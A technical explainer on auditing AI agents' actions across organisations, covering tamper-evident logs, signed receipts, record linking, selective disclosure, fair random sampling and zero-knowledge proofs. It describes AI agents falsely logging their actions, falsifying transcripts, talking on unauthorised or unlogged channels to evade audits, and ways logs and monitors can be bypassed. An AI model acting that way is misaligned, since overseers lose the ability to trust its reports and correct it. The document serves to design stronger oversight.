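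Deleting an entry's key works only if nobody can produce the key again. Agent Flight Recorder derives each entry's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore note that deleting an entry's key is not enough, and they recommend destroying or replacing the batch key. But anyone who still has the master secret can derive the batch key again. Independent random keys avoid this problem, and a million 32-byte keys would take up only 32 megabytes.

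aiAuthZ deletes the encrypted content itself and leaves the key alone. The chain remains valid because it covers a hash of the content and not the ciphertext. However, the gateway encrypts everything under one master key, so the content would still be readable in any backup made before the deletion.

Sharif's draft replaces the erased record with a "tombstone", which records when and why it was deleted. The next record still contains a hash of the original, which doesn't match the tombstone. The tombstone therefore keeps the original hash too, and the verifier is supposed to accept the break. But the draft's instructions for checking a chain don't mention this exception, so a verifier that followed them exactly would report tampering.

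A dishonest firm could also replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone and invent a request for erasure. The auditor would see that a record was gone but couldn't check why. The tombstone keeps the old record's signature, but nobody can verify that signature without the deleted text. A new signature from somebody independent who had seen the request would be more useful.

### Is the remaining hash personal data?

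A tombstone in Sharif's format should also keep a plain hash of the original content, if the record had one, as proof that the content existed. If the clinic has 5,000 patients and the booking form offers 200 complaints, there are a million combinations. Someone who knows the rest of the message can hash them all within a second or so and identify the patient, so it is hard to regard such a hash as anonymous. Sharif seems to partly agree, having told firms in the same draft to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form".

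European regulators have mostly been cautious about calling hashes anonymous. In 2019 the Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint paper on hashing. They treated it mainly as pseudonymisation, which replaces a name with a code but leaves the data personal. An organisation that claims a hash is anonymous must show that the risk of identifying someone from it is low enough.

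If an organisation hashes names with a secret key, deleting the key afterwards helps protect them, but perhaps not completely. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities still listed this method under pseudonymisation. One difficulty is that the same name always gives the same hash under the same key, so a reader can tell which entries concern the same person. Using a fresh random number for every entry removes that link.

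The French authority, CNIL, wrote in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that once an organisation has erased the information needed to verify a suitable commitment, nobody can prove or check what the commitment contained, so it no longer threatens confidentiality. CNIL did not call this erasure in the strict sense. It said that the method comes close to giving people the effect of their right to erasure, but that its equivalence to erasure still needed assessment. The European Data Protection Board took a similar position in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. It generally treats hashed personal data as personal data, but accepts that deleting the related data outside the blockchain can make what remains anonymous.

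Under this guidance, a firm should assume that a plain hash of personal data is itself personal data. It is much easier to argue that a commitment is anonymous if its random number no longer exists, especially if it is a Pedersen commitment, which hides its content unconditionally. The surrounding fields can still identify the person, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recognise when they decline to claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. If the log names the agent "appointments-anna-berg" and gives the time of its message to a cancer clinic, the entry is about Anna Berg even if nobody can open the commitment.

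## Who should write the record if the agent may be faulty or dishonest?

A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false when they were written. Suppose the buyer's agent is supposed to order 500 pumps through the seller's ordering service but orders 550, then writes "ordered 500 pumps" in its log. Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses only ensure that nobody can change the 500 undetected afterwards. The buyer's firm would find out about the extra 50 pumps, which cost $42,000, when the seller delivered them.

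A false record may be an honest mistake, since language models sometimes misreport their own work, or it may be deliberate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, AI agents in security tests at OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised channel. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed, though only on a small scale.

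### Possible authors of the record

| Author | What it sees | Possible reason for a false record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its instructions, its calls and the answers | To hide an error or a forbidden action |
| The agent's runtime | Every tool call it carries out | The operator wants to hide a fault |
| A proxy run by the operator | Every call that passes through it | The operator wants to hide a fault |
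| The service that the agent calls | The request as it arrived, and what the service did | To bill for invented calls or hide its own error |
| Agent and service jointly | The calls on which both agree | Something that benefits both sides |

The agent has the most information, but whatever makes it order the wrong quantity may also make it log the wrong quantity. The runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, can keep a more reliable record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that writes a receipt for each call, with hashes of the input and output and a MAC under a key the model doesn't have. The model therefore can't fabricate a receipt for an email search that never ran. But the MAC doesn't cover some fields, such as the number of results, so a careful checker would count the results in the output itself.

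This catches a model's errors but not its operator's lies, because the operator runs the runtime and can access the key, as Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents*. A proxy such as aiAuthZ's gateway has the same weakness. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes a format for a proxy's receipts. Each receipt records who decided whether to allow a tool call, which tool it was for, what the decision was and when it was made. Anyone can check the signature offline, but in Farley's sample software the proxy's operator signs the receipts.

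The called service has the order it actually received, even if the agent's log differs. But it doesn't have the owner's instructions to the agent, and it may have a stake in the outcome. Figuera compares the service to a notary, but unlike a notary, the seller would profit from the deal, in this case an order for 550 pumps.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions. Signing commits the organisation to the record's accuracy, which is useful if the other organisation's record conflicts with it. The signature doesn't prove that the action happened.

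### Joint signing

If both sides sign, neither can misstate the order alone. The buyer's software signs the order, including the quantity and a number used only once. The seller's service then signs its answer together with a hash of the signed order. The seller can't change the quantity from 500 to 550 without the buyer's key, and the buyer's firm can't claim it ordered 500 if its agent signed for 550.

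Signet, an open-source project, uses a form of joint signing for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to tools. According to Figuera, the server that provides the tool signs its responses with its own key. But Figuera's comparison table lists Signet as having no receiver signature, which seems to contradict this. The operator controls the storage where Signet's receipts are kept, so it could delete an unfavorable one.

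Joint signing also gives an advantage to whoever signs last. The seller's service receives the signed order before it sends anything back, so it can accept the order and withhold its own signature. A relay that both firms trust could prevent this by collecting both signatures before releasing either.

The buyer can't easily replace a missing signature with other evidence. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that checks saved evidence without contacting either firm. The program accepts that a message was received only if the recipient signed a receipt, because neither a successful transmission nor a log entry shows that the recipient got it. In one test, the prototype rejected all 17 faulty sets of evidence, but the workflows were synthetic and the same people ran the log and its witness.

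### Sello

Figuera's protocol, Sello, is designed for an owner who trusts neither the agent nor its operator. It assumes that an attacker may control both, but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key. In the pump sale, it would work like this:

1. The buyer's firm gives its public encryption key to a token issuer. The issuer puts the key into an authorization token, a signed digital pass that the agent shows to services, and signs the token.
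2. The buyer's agent sends its order and the token to the seller's ordering service.
3. The service checks the issuer's signature and either carries out the order or refuses it.
4. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts the receipt to the key in the token and signs the ciphertext together with a readable header, which contains a hash of the token.
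5. The service sends the package to a public Merkle log with witnesses, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. The buyer's firm hashes its own copy of the token and searches the log for that value. It checks the inclusion proof and the service's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

The token has to contain the owner's key because the service usually has no other reliable way to find it. If the agent could supply the key separately, a hijacked agent could supply the attacker's key, and the service would issue a valid receipt that the owner couldn't read. When the key is inside the token, replacing it would invalidate the issuer's signature, so someone who steals the token can't redirect the receipts. This protection requires an issuer that the operator doesn't control, since otherwise the operator could obtain a token containing its own key.

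The receipt contains hashes, not the order itself. If the agent wrongly logged 500 pumps, the firm can hash that order and see that the result doesn't match the hash in the receipt. It can then try other quantities until one matches. Plain hashes are weak because short records can be guessed this way, but here that helps the owner, and the encryption keeps outsiders from doing the same. Guessing won't work for a long document, so the owner needs to get the text from someone else, though services can add readable details to the encrypted part.

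The readable header shows which service signed and which token the agent used. Every service that receives the token can compute its hash and use the hash to look up the agent's other calls. The seller could therefore see that the buyer's agent had also called a rival manufacturer, though not what it asked. A separate token for each service would prevent this.

Sello also has a sensible rule for stolen signing keys. A thief can backdate a receipt but can't choose when the log adds it. The owner therefore rejects a receipt if the log added it after the service revoked the key, whatever date the receipt gives. Forgeries that reach the log between theft and revocation still pass.

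Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the request's length. An owner could check 100,000 of them, about 47 megabytes, in about 32 seconds. Figuera ran these tests on an Apple laptop with a simulated log in the same program, so the times don't include reaching a real log. Services can avoid that delay by submitting receipts in the background, but then the agent gets its answer before the receipt is safely in the log.

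One independent researcher created Sello and published the paper as a draft in May 2026, reporting no adoption. Sello's documentation from June lists checking proofs from a live public log and managing services' identities as future work, though a real deployment would need both. As of 11 November 2026, Sello's Python package had had no new release since 16 June, and no outside review or use of the protocol seems to have appeared. The cryptographic components are standard, but nobody has shown that the whole system works between real organisations.

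### Calls without a receipt

Sello produces no receipt if the agent calls a service that doesn't take part, or if the agent acts without calling a service. An owner who finds nothing in the log therefore can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted in one of these ways.

A participating service can also lie. It might help the operator conceal a call, or invent one for its own benefit, since it has the token and its own signing key. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action. This would help with a purchase that also involves a bank and a shipping company, but not with a call that involved only one service.

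Even when the receipts exist, the owner may not get them all. If a log contains 20 receipts for a token and the log's operator returns only 10, those 10 still pass every check. The owner could download the whole log and search it, or have services submit each receipt to several independent logs. The operator could also sign a statement that the answer was complete, which would at least make the operator answerable for an omission.

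The greatest obstacle may be that services have little reason to issue receipts, which create work for them and evidence that customers could use against them. Figuera hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems will withhold money until one exists, or that customers will pay more for services that issue them. The hope for regulation rests partly on the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, but a company can meet those with its own logs. A large buyer that makes receipts a condition of its contracts seems more likely to get them.

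### Detecting omissions

An auditor can notice a missing entry only by comparing the record with something that shows what it should contain. For records of agent evaluations, *ClaimReceipt* (2026) requires a list whose author committed to it in advance. In a test with 30 transactions, the method distinguished complete evidence from a record with no final entry and from one whose private contents were unavailable.

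Sequence numbers can serve the same purpose if the buyer's agent numbers its calls to all services in one series and each service includes the number in its receipt. Services would have to refuse unnumbered calls, because a dishonest agent could leave a call unnumbered. The token issuer could keep a more reliable count by issuing a single-use token for each call. The issuer's list of tokens would show how many receipts to expect, but the agent would have to contact the issuer before every call.

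Figuera also suggests that selected services send a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. If the heartbeats stop, someone may be blocking receipts. But heartbeats can't reveal a call to a service outside the system.

Another remedy is to match the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments sent in March, and requires an approval for the specific recipient and file. The agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. The auditor has to compare the logs in both directions. An email in the agent's log that the gateway never delivered may be a fabrication, while a delivery missing from the agent's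 log is an omission.

For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent logged that a user had clicked to confirm, but the server recorded no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. The auditor can't judge a third email, because the agent's entry lacks an identifier and the server's log for that hour is lost. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the records cover every email and that every email had an approval.

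Matching works only if the second record covers everything, which here means that every email must leave through the gateway. The entries also need enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging an action and logging enough to reconstruct it. A log that shows an order to the pump seller but not the quantity would not reveal the extra 50 pumps.

The remaining option is to refuse to act without a record. *CATP* (2026), a design for controlling agents on a local machine, releases an action only after saving its audit entry to disk. The machine's operator could still bypass the rule, and a receipt can't prove that they didn't. The rule is harder to evade if the seller applies it, for example by not shipping pumps until the order is in a log that both firms can read.

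An entry made before an action shows only what the agent was about to do, so the software should add a second entry with the result. If the software crashes between the two, the auditor can see from the missing second entry which action to check. Requiring an entry before every action also means that all work stops if the log fails, which a firm might accept for payments but not for every web search.

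### Linking records across organisations

To match records from several firms, an auditor has to know which entries belong to the same job. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to link them in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual IETF draft from May. Their architecture has three layers:

- Each participant records its own part. The user's software records the request, the agents record actions and delegations, and services record what they did.
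- Each request carries an audit context, which includes an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the preceding event and the chain of parties on whose behalf the agent acts. It can travel in the web request's headers or inside the authorization token.
- Optionally, an independent service registers the records in a transparency log, and hardware or software can attest to the environment that produced them.

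The draft describes four types of record: interactions (such as prompts and approvals), actions, delegations, and changes in an agent's permissions. The last type lets an auditor work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment, even if somebody extended its permissions halfway through the job.

In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version with an example in which a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To find the fault, the auditor would start with the airline's record of the sale and follow the references back. If the user's agent asked for an economy fare and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the agency should pay the refund.

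The shared identifiers connect the records, so no central party has to assemble this trail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead gives the task of keeping records coherent across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That suits a system with one coordinator, but the two pump firms have none. In Codex, it would also give the task to OpenAI, which already hides the agents' instructions from the user.

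The September version also lets agents exchange copies of their records. If each pump firm holds the other's records, neither can secretly rewrite its own. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this places more trust in the firms than independent storage would.

Even when the messages are encrypted, an outside service could learn from the links how large a job is, who took part earlier and how the agents divided the work. The May version suggests replacing the chain of participants with an opaque identifier at the organisation's boundary, so that only the originating firm can look up who they were. It also suggests using different identifiers for different services. Both measures make it harder for an outside auditor to match records without the firm's help.

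The proposal is still at an early stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, but named no software that already implemented the idea. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. According to the May draft, the architecture also can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties.

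### Unlogged channels

Two agents that want to avoid an audit can talk outside the audited channel. A shared folder, a comment field or a public website may serve as a channel, although nobody set it up as one.

A firm can reduce the risk by blocking every network connection except those through a gateway that records them, and by separating agents that have no reason to share files. The gateway can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so the firm has to compare the gateway's record with the text that the agent's software saved, and should look into any connection with no saved text. Readable text can also carry a meaning that its reader misses, so the firm should also check what the agents did, for instance by comparing the number of pumps delivered with the number it wanted.

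## How can an auditor be shown part of a record and nothing else?

An auditor rarely needs everything in a record. To check that the right person approved the pump contract in time, the auditor needs the date and the approving officer's name, but not the price. An ordinary signature covers the whole text, so if the buyer's firm blacks out the price, the auditor can no longer check the signature.

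Selective disclosure means revealing chosen parts of a signed or committed record so that an auditor can verify them, while the rest stays hidden. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) specifies SD-JWT, the IETF's standard method. A JSON Web Token is a signed document in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

### Salted hashes

SD-JWT has an issuer who signs the document, a holder who keeps it and a verifier who checks it. In the pump sale, both agents can sign as issuers, the buyer's firm is the holder and the auditor is the verifier.

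1. For each field, the agents' software draws a random number, the salt, and puts it in a short list with the field's name and value. This list is called a disclosure.
2. The software hashes each disclosure. The contract that the agents sign contains only the hashes, in shuffled order, and both firms keep the disclosures.
3. For the audit, the buyer's firm sends the signed contract with the disclosures for the date and the officer.
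4. The auditor checks the signatures, hashes the two disclosures and looks for the results among the signed hashes.

| Field | What the agents sign | What the auditor gets besides the hash |
|---|---|---|
| Date | H(r1, "date", "13 January 2026") | r1, "date", "13 January 2026" |
| Approving officer | H(r2, "approved by", "R. Hale") | r2, "approved by", "R. Hale" |
| Price | H(r3, "price", 840) | Nothing |
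| Quantity | H(r4, "quantity", 500) | Nothing |

The buyer's firm can't replace R. Hale with a more senior officer, because the hash of the changed disclosure would not be in the signed contract.

The salt prevents the auditor from guessing a hidden value, as the random number does in a commitment. Without it, the auditor would find a whole-number price from 1 to 10,000 in at most 10,000 guesses. Fett and colleagues recommend a salt of at least 128 bits, which raises the maximum to at least 10,000 × 2^128, or about 3 × 10^42.

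Each field also needs its own salt. If the agents used one salt for the whole contract, they would reveal it to the auditor when they disclosed the date, and the auditor could then find the price in 10,000 guesses.

Mobile driving licences in the ISO's mdoc format work in much the same way, according to *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026). *PCM* (2026) proposes messages that carry evidence of an AI agent's tool calls. The record of each decision contains a freshly salted commitment to the call's arguments, so the agent can reveal the arguments of one call and keep the others hidden. *Mandato* (2026) also replaces sensitive values in an agent's log with hash commitments, so the operator doesn't have to keep personal data in bulk.

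### Hidden names and decoys

SD-JWT's designers mainly had identity documents in mind, and some of the format's privacy features make auditing harder. It hides the names of undisclosed fields as well as their values. If the contract had an undisclosed field for a consultant's fee, the auditor would see one more hash but wouldn't know what it stood for. The issuer may also add decoy hashes that match no field, so that the verifier can't count the real ones. A firm that didn't want to disclose the fee could claim that the fee's hash was a decoy.

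The pump firms can avoid both problems by leaving the field names readable, which the format allows, and using blank fields instead of decoys. A blank field has a real salt, so a firm can open it and show that it is empty. The auditor should also list the required fields in advance and reject a contract if any of them is missing or closed.

The auditor can pass on whatever the firm discloses, and others can verify it from the agents' signatures. With SD-JWT's optional key binding feature, the holder signs each presentation for one named verifier. This stops the auditor from posing as the holder to anyone who requires key binding, but it can't stop the auditor from revealing a disclosed name.

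### Merkle leaves and redactable signatures

An SD-JWT contains a hash of every field, including those the holder doesn't reveal. This is fine for a contract with ten fields, but a million log entries would need 32 megabytes of hashes. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only the signed root and a short inclusion proof for each revealed entry, though the entries still need salts.

In Agent Flight Recorder, the log of tool calls described earlier, the operator opens individual entries by handing over their decryption keys. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those entries and checks that they match their leaves in the tree. But Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this limits the auditor only if the operator cooperates and keeps the key for the whole batch to itself. If a court orders the operator to hand over that key, the auditor can read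 every entry in the batch.

A Merkle proof reveals the position of the opened entry, and the size of the tree shows how many entries remain hidden. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) uses a Merkle tree for lists of the components in a piece of software. The supplier encrypts the sensitive fields so that only readers with the right keys can open them. Each of these fields keeps its place in the tree and is marked as redacted, so every reader can see where something is missing.

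A redactable signature lets the holder of a signed document cut parts out and still have a valid signature for the rest, without the signer's key. A simple way to do this is to sign a list of salted hashes. Some schemes leave a visible gap for each cut, while others hide that the holder cut anything. The second kind protects privacy better but doesn't suit most audits, because the buyer's firm could cut out the clause about the consultant's fee and present the rest as the whole contract.

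### BBS signatures

If the buyer's firm shows the date to one auditor and the quantity to another, the two auditors can tell that they saw the same contract by comparing the signatures and hashes they received. Auditors can make this link under any method that shows the original signature, even if the holder opens no fields.

Presentations are unlinkable if nobody can tell whether they come from the same document. An SD-JWT issuer can partly achieve this by making a batch of copies, each with fresh salts and keys, so that the holder can show a different one to each verifier. The issuer also has to round or randomise the timestamps. Fett and colleagues concede that the issuer can still recognise each copy if a verifier forwards it to them.

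BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, make every presentation look different. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *The BBS Signature Scheme*. The signer signs a list of messages m1 to mL, in this case the fields of the contract. Apart from a term for general information about the document, the arithmetic is:

B = g · h1^m1 · h2^m2 · … · hL^mL

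A = B^(1/(x + e))

The numbers g and h1 to hL are public, x is the signer's private key and e is a random number. The signature consists of A and e, and its length doesn't depend on the number of fields. B resembles a Pedersen commitment to all the fields, but has no random factor to hide them. Someone who obtained A and e and knew the other fields could therefore test guesses at the price.

For this reason, the holder never shows the signature itself. For each presentation, the holder disguises A with fresh random numbers, reveals the chosen fields, and proves in zero knowledge that it knows a valid signature on both those fields and the hidden ones. Two proofs look unrelated even if they come from the same signature.

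The verifier must know how many fields the signer signed and the positions of the opened ones, so it also learns how many fields are hidden and where they are. An unusual number of fields can identify a contract. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, 2025), a later revision of the scheme, warns that a unique value, such as a contract number, can do the same if the firm reveals it to both auditors. It also explains that a large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures but couldn't extract the hidden fields from a proof. BBS proofs, like Pedersen commitments, therefore suit prices that must stay secret for decades.

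*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in tests, making a proof took about 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8, compared with roughly 0.1 milliseconds to check an ordinary signature. An auditor could still check 10,000 contracts in less than three minutes.

| Method | Number of hidden fields | Their positions | Can two auditors link what they saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT | Visible, unless the issuer adds decoys | Hidden for named fields, visible for items in a list | Yes, unless the holder uses separate copies |
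| Salted Merkle tree | Visible from the tree's size | Visible | Yes |
| Redactable signature | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Usually |
| BBS | Visible | Visible | Only through the opened values or an unusual format |

Unlinkability can also harm an audit. If the buyer's firm has to show that an officer approved ten contracts, it could present one approved contract ten times. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the contract numbers. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) propose an extension in *BBS per Verifier Linkability* for verifiers who need to track the proofs they receive.

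SD-JWT is the more mature choice. The IETF published it as RFC 9901, a Proposed Standard, in November 2025. BBS is a draft of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, which intends to publish it as an informational document, not a standard. In June 2026, the draft, *The BBS Signature Scheme* (IRTF, 2026), was at revision 10, dated 8 January, and had no RFC number. Credential formats that use BBS are even less mature. One of them, *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026), is an individual draft from the same month.

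### Who chooses the entries

With all these methods, the holder decides what to open. The buyer's firm can't alter a contract, but it can show the auditor 300 contracts with proper approvals and leave out ten that nobody approved. The auditor should therefore choose the entries at random, after the firm has committed to all of them.

If a share p of the entries is bad, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one bad entry is therefore

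1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of bad entries | Chance of finding one in 300 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | About 3 million |

The formula allows the auditor to draw the same entry twice. Drawing only different entries improves the chance of finding a bad one if the sample is a large part of the log. In a log of 1,000 entries with ten bad ones, a sample of 300 different entries has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one bad entry. But if a log of a million entries has only one bad entry, the auditor would have to open 950,000 entries for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

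Auditors also have to recognise a bad entry when they read it. If they overlook half of the bad entries they read, the 95 per cent in the first row falls to 78 per cent.

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen entries and finds none bad, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of all entries are bad. A log of a million entries could still contain nearly 10,000 bad ones. Sampling can therefore show whether officers routinely skip approvals, but it is unlikely to find the one message that offers a price of $800 in return for a consultant's fee.

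Heavy penalties don't make sampling an effective deterrent in such cases. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates that deterring someone who cares only about expected profit takes a penalty of at least (1 − P)/P times the gain, where P is the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 10 per cent, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain. For the purchasing manager who wants to pocket $25,000 by changing one entry in a million, 300 draws would be a deterrent only if the penalty were about $83 million.

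To catch rare but serious breaches, the auditor should check every entry in the categories where they are likely to occur. If only 2,000 of the million entries concern prices or payments, the auditor can feasibly open them all and catch any breach among them. The firm must commit to each entry's category beforehand, and the auditor should sample the remaining entries for mislabelled ones. The auditor could still miss a bribe offered in a message about delivery dates, and so should also compare the log with bank and delivery records.

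### A fair draw

Before the draw, the firm must commit to a salted hash of every entry, the number of entries, the sample size and the selection method. It must not be able to predict the random number. The draw covers only the entries the firm committed to, so if it left the ten unapproved contracts out of the list, no random sample would include them. The auditor therefore still has to check the list against outside records, such as the relay's message counters.

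If only the auditor needs to be convinced, the auditor can choose the random number after receiving the hashes. But a regulator who relies on the auditor's report would have to trust that the auditor didn't choose a number that favors a paying client. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol, NoCherry, in which neither the auditor nor the client controls the number. It uses drand, a public randomness beacon whose operators jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or choose the value unless a minimum number of operators collude.

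1. The firm signs the list of salted hashes, together with the number of the beacon's current round and a name agreed for this audit, such as "pump contracts 2026". It sends the list to several independent servers.
2. Each server notes the time of arrival and accepts the list only if the value from two rounds later is still more than a second away. It never switches to a different round, so all the servers that accept the list use the same value.
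3. When that value appears, three to six seconds after the firm signed, anyone with the list can compute the selection. In one variant, the beacon's value serves as the key for a MAC over each entry's hash, and the protocol selects the entry if the result falls below a threshold.
4. Each server signs a receipt, and the firm opens the selected entries. Anyone with the receipts can check that these are the right ones.

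NoCherry's servers accept only one list under each agreed name. Otherwise the firm could shuffle the entries, register several versions of the list and show the auditor only the most favourable sample. Suppose ten of 1,000 entries are bad and the protocol selects 100. The firm has a 35 per cent chance of getting a sample with no bad entries if it has one attempt, but an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one such sample if it has five.

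The firm also learns the selection before the auditor does, so it might abandon the audit if the selection is unfavorable and blame a server failure. To prevent this, the auditor asks the servers afterwards which list they registered under the name, and fails the firm if it doesn't complete that audit. Under this rule, an honest firm can also fail because of a genuine server failure.

This works as long as at least one of the servers the auditor requires is honest. If all of them colluded with the firm, they could accept a list after the draw and backdate it.

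In tests with three servers and the live beacon, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. Committing to 100,000 entries took 0.2 seconds on a laptop and produced about 6.7 megabytes of data. Karamuk and colleagues ran the servers locally, so they didn't measure delays on a real network. They also have not yet reported on a real audit.

Repeated sampling gradually exposes the record. If an auditor draws a new random 10 per cent of the same contracts every year, they will have opened about 65 per cent of them after ten years. The firm can limit what this reveals by also hiding some fields, so that the auditor sees the date and approving officer of each contract drawn but not its price.

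### Refusing to open an entry

Cryptography can't force the firm to open an entry. If the auditor simply left out the entries the firm refused to open, the firm would refuse to open the bad ones and every sample would look clean. Karamuk and colleagues therefore recommend counting a refusal as a failed entry. They point out that US auditing standards take a similar approach to selected items that an auditor can't examine.

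The penalty for refusing must be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst thing the entry might contain. If a refusal costs $10,000 and a proven bribe costs $1 million, a firm with a bribe to hide will refuse. This rule also penalizes an honest firm that has lost a salt, so firms should keep backups. In the pump sale, the seller's firm has the same disclosures and can open the contract if the buyer can't.

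A firm may also have had to erase an entry because someone asked it to delete their data. It should record the erasure before committing to the list, because an auditor has good reason to doubt an erasure that the firm first mentions after the draw.

If the firm objects that an entry is too sensitive for this auditor, they can agree on another examiner to read it and report only whether it complies. If the firm's AI provider encrypts the agents' instructions, as OpenAI does in Codex, the firm can't open those entries for anyone, so it should agree with the auditor before the draw on how to treat them.

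## Can a message be checked against a rule without being read?

Selective disclosure shows the auditor some of the text, but often the auditor only wants a yes or no answer, such as whether the month's purchases stayed within budget or whether the agent sent a bank account number to a stranger. The firm can prove the answer mathematically without revealing the text. Alternatively, both firms can let a program read the message inside a sealed part of a computer that releases only the answer.

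### A small zero-knowledge proof

Recall the toy Pedersen commitment C = g^m h^r, with g = 2 and h = 3, multiplied modulo 23, and exponents that run from 0 to 10. Suppose the pump contract has a field for a consultant's fee, and the buyer's firm has committed to it as C = 13. The firm says the fee is zero. If so, C is simply h^r, and the firm knows r, which is 5. It can prove this without revealing r:

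1. The firm draws a random number k = 2 and sends t = h^k = 9.
2. The auditor sends a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The firm replies with s = k + c × r = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. The auditor checks that h^s equals t × C^c. Both are 16 modulo 23.

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and this one has them all. Completeness means that an honest firm with a true statement always passes. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of a record.)

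Soundness means that a firm with a false statement almost certainly fails. A firm that could answer two different challenges for the same t could compute r from its two answers. So a firm that doesn't know r can prepare for only one challenge, and has a 1 in 11 chance of receiving it. In the groups that real systems use, the chance is negligible. If the fee weren't zero, the firm couldn't know a suitable r, because knowing one would let it open the commitment in two ways.

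The proof is zero-knowledge because the auditor could have written the whole exchange alone, by picking s = 6 and c = 3 first and then computing t = h^s / C^c, which gives 9. The auditor therefore can't learn anything new about r from the exchange. For the same reason, a record of the exchange isn't proof to anyone else. Firms that want a proof anyone can check usually compute the challenge as a hash of t and the statement, so that they can't choose t after seeing the challenge.

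### Checking a budget without seeing the prices

Multiplying Pedersen commitments adds up their contents:

C1 × C2 × C3 = g^(m1 + m2 + m3) × h^(r1 + r2 + r3)

Suppose the buyer's firm spends 4 on pumps, 1 on pipes and 2 on valves, in units of $100,000. With the random numbers 7, 5 and 3, the commitments are 9, 3 and 16. The auditor multiplies them and gets 18 modulo 23. The firm then opens only this product by revealing the total spent, 7, and the sum of the random numbers, which is 15, or 4 modulo 11. The auditor computes 2^7 × 3^4 modulo 23 and also gets 18, which confirms the total without revealing the cost of any item.

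If the total is secret too, the firm has to prove that it doesn't exceed the budget, say 8. The auditor can compute a commitment to the unspent amount by dividing g^8 by 18. The firm must then show that this amount isn't negative, but the exponents run from 0 to 10 and then start again at 0, so −1 is the same as 10. A firm that had spent 9 would appear to have 10 left. Larger groups have the same problem, since an overspend of one dollar would look like an enormous surplus.

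A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between 0 and a sensible maximum, such as 2^32 − 1. The firm needs one for the unspent amount and one for each purchase. Otherwise it could add a fake purchase of minus $300,000 and bring an overspent total back under the budget.

In a simple range proof, the firm commits to each binary digit of the number separately. The auditor checks that these commitments, each raised to the matching power of two, multiply to the original commitment. The firm then proves that each digit is 0 or 1. A commitment D hides 0 if D is a power of h, and hides 1 if D/g is. The firm runs the four-step proof for both possibilities and fakes the false one by choosing its challenge in advance. The two challenges must add up to the one the auditor sends, so the firm can fake only one proof, and the auditor can't tell which. A 32-bit range takes 32 such proofs. Bulletproofs,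 a method that Bünz and colleagues published in 2018, reduces the proof for a 64-bit range to under 700 bytes.

The arithmetic can't reveal a fourth purchase that the firm never committed to. The sellers should also sign the commitments, because otherwise the firm could commit to lower prices than it paid.

### Proving that encrypted traffic obeys a rule

A middlebox, such as a school's filter, is a network device that enforces rules on the traffic passing through it. Normally it has to read the traffic, for instance by intercepting TLS connections. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) proposes that users' software instead prove to the middlebox that their encrypted traffic follows the rules. The website receives an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection and needs no changes.

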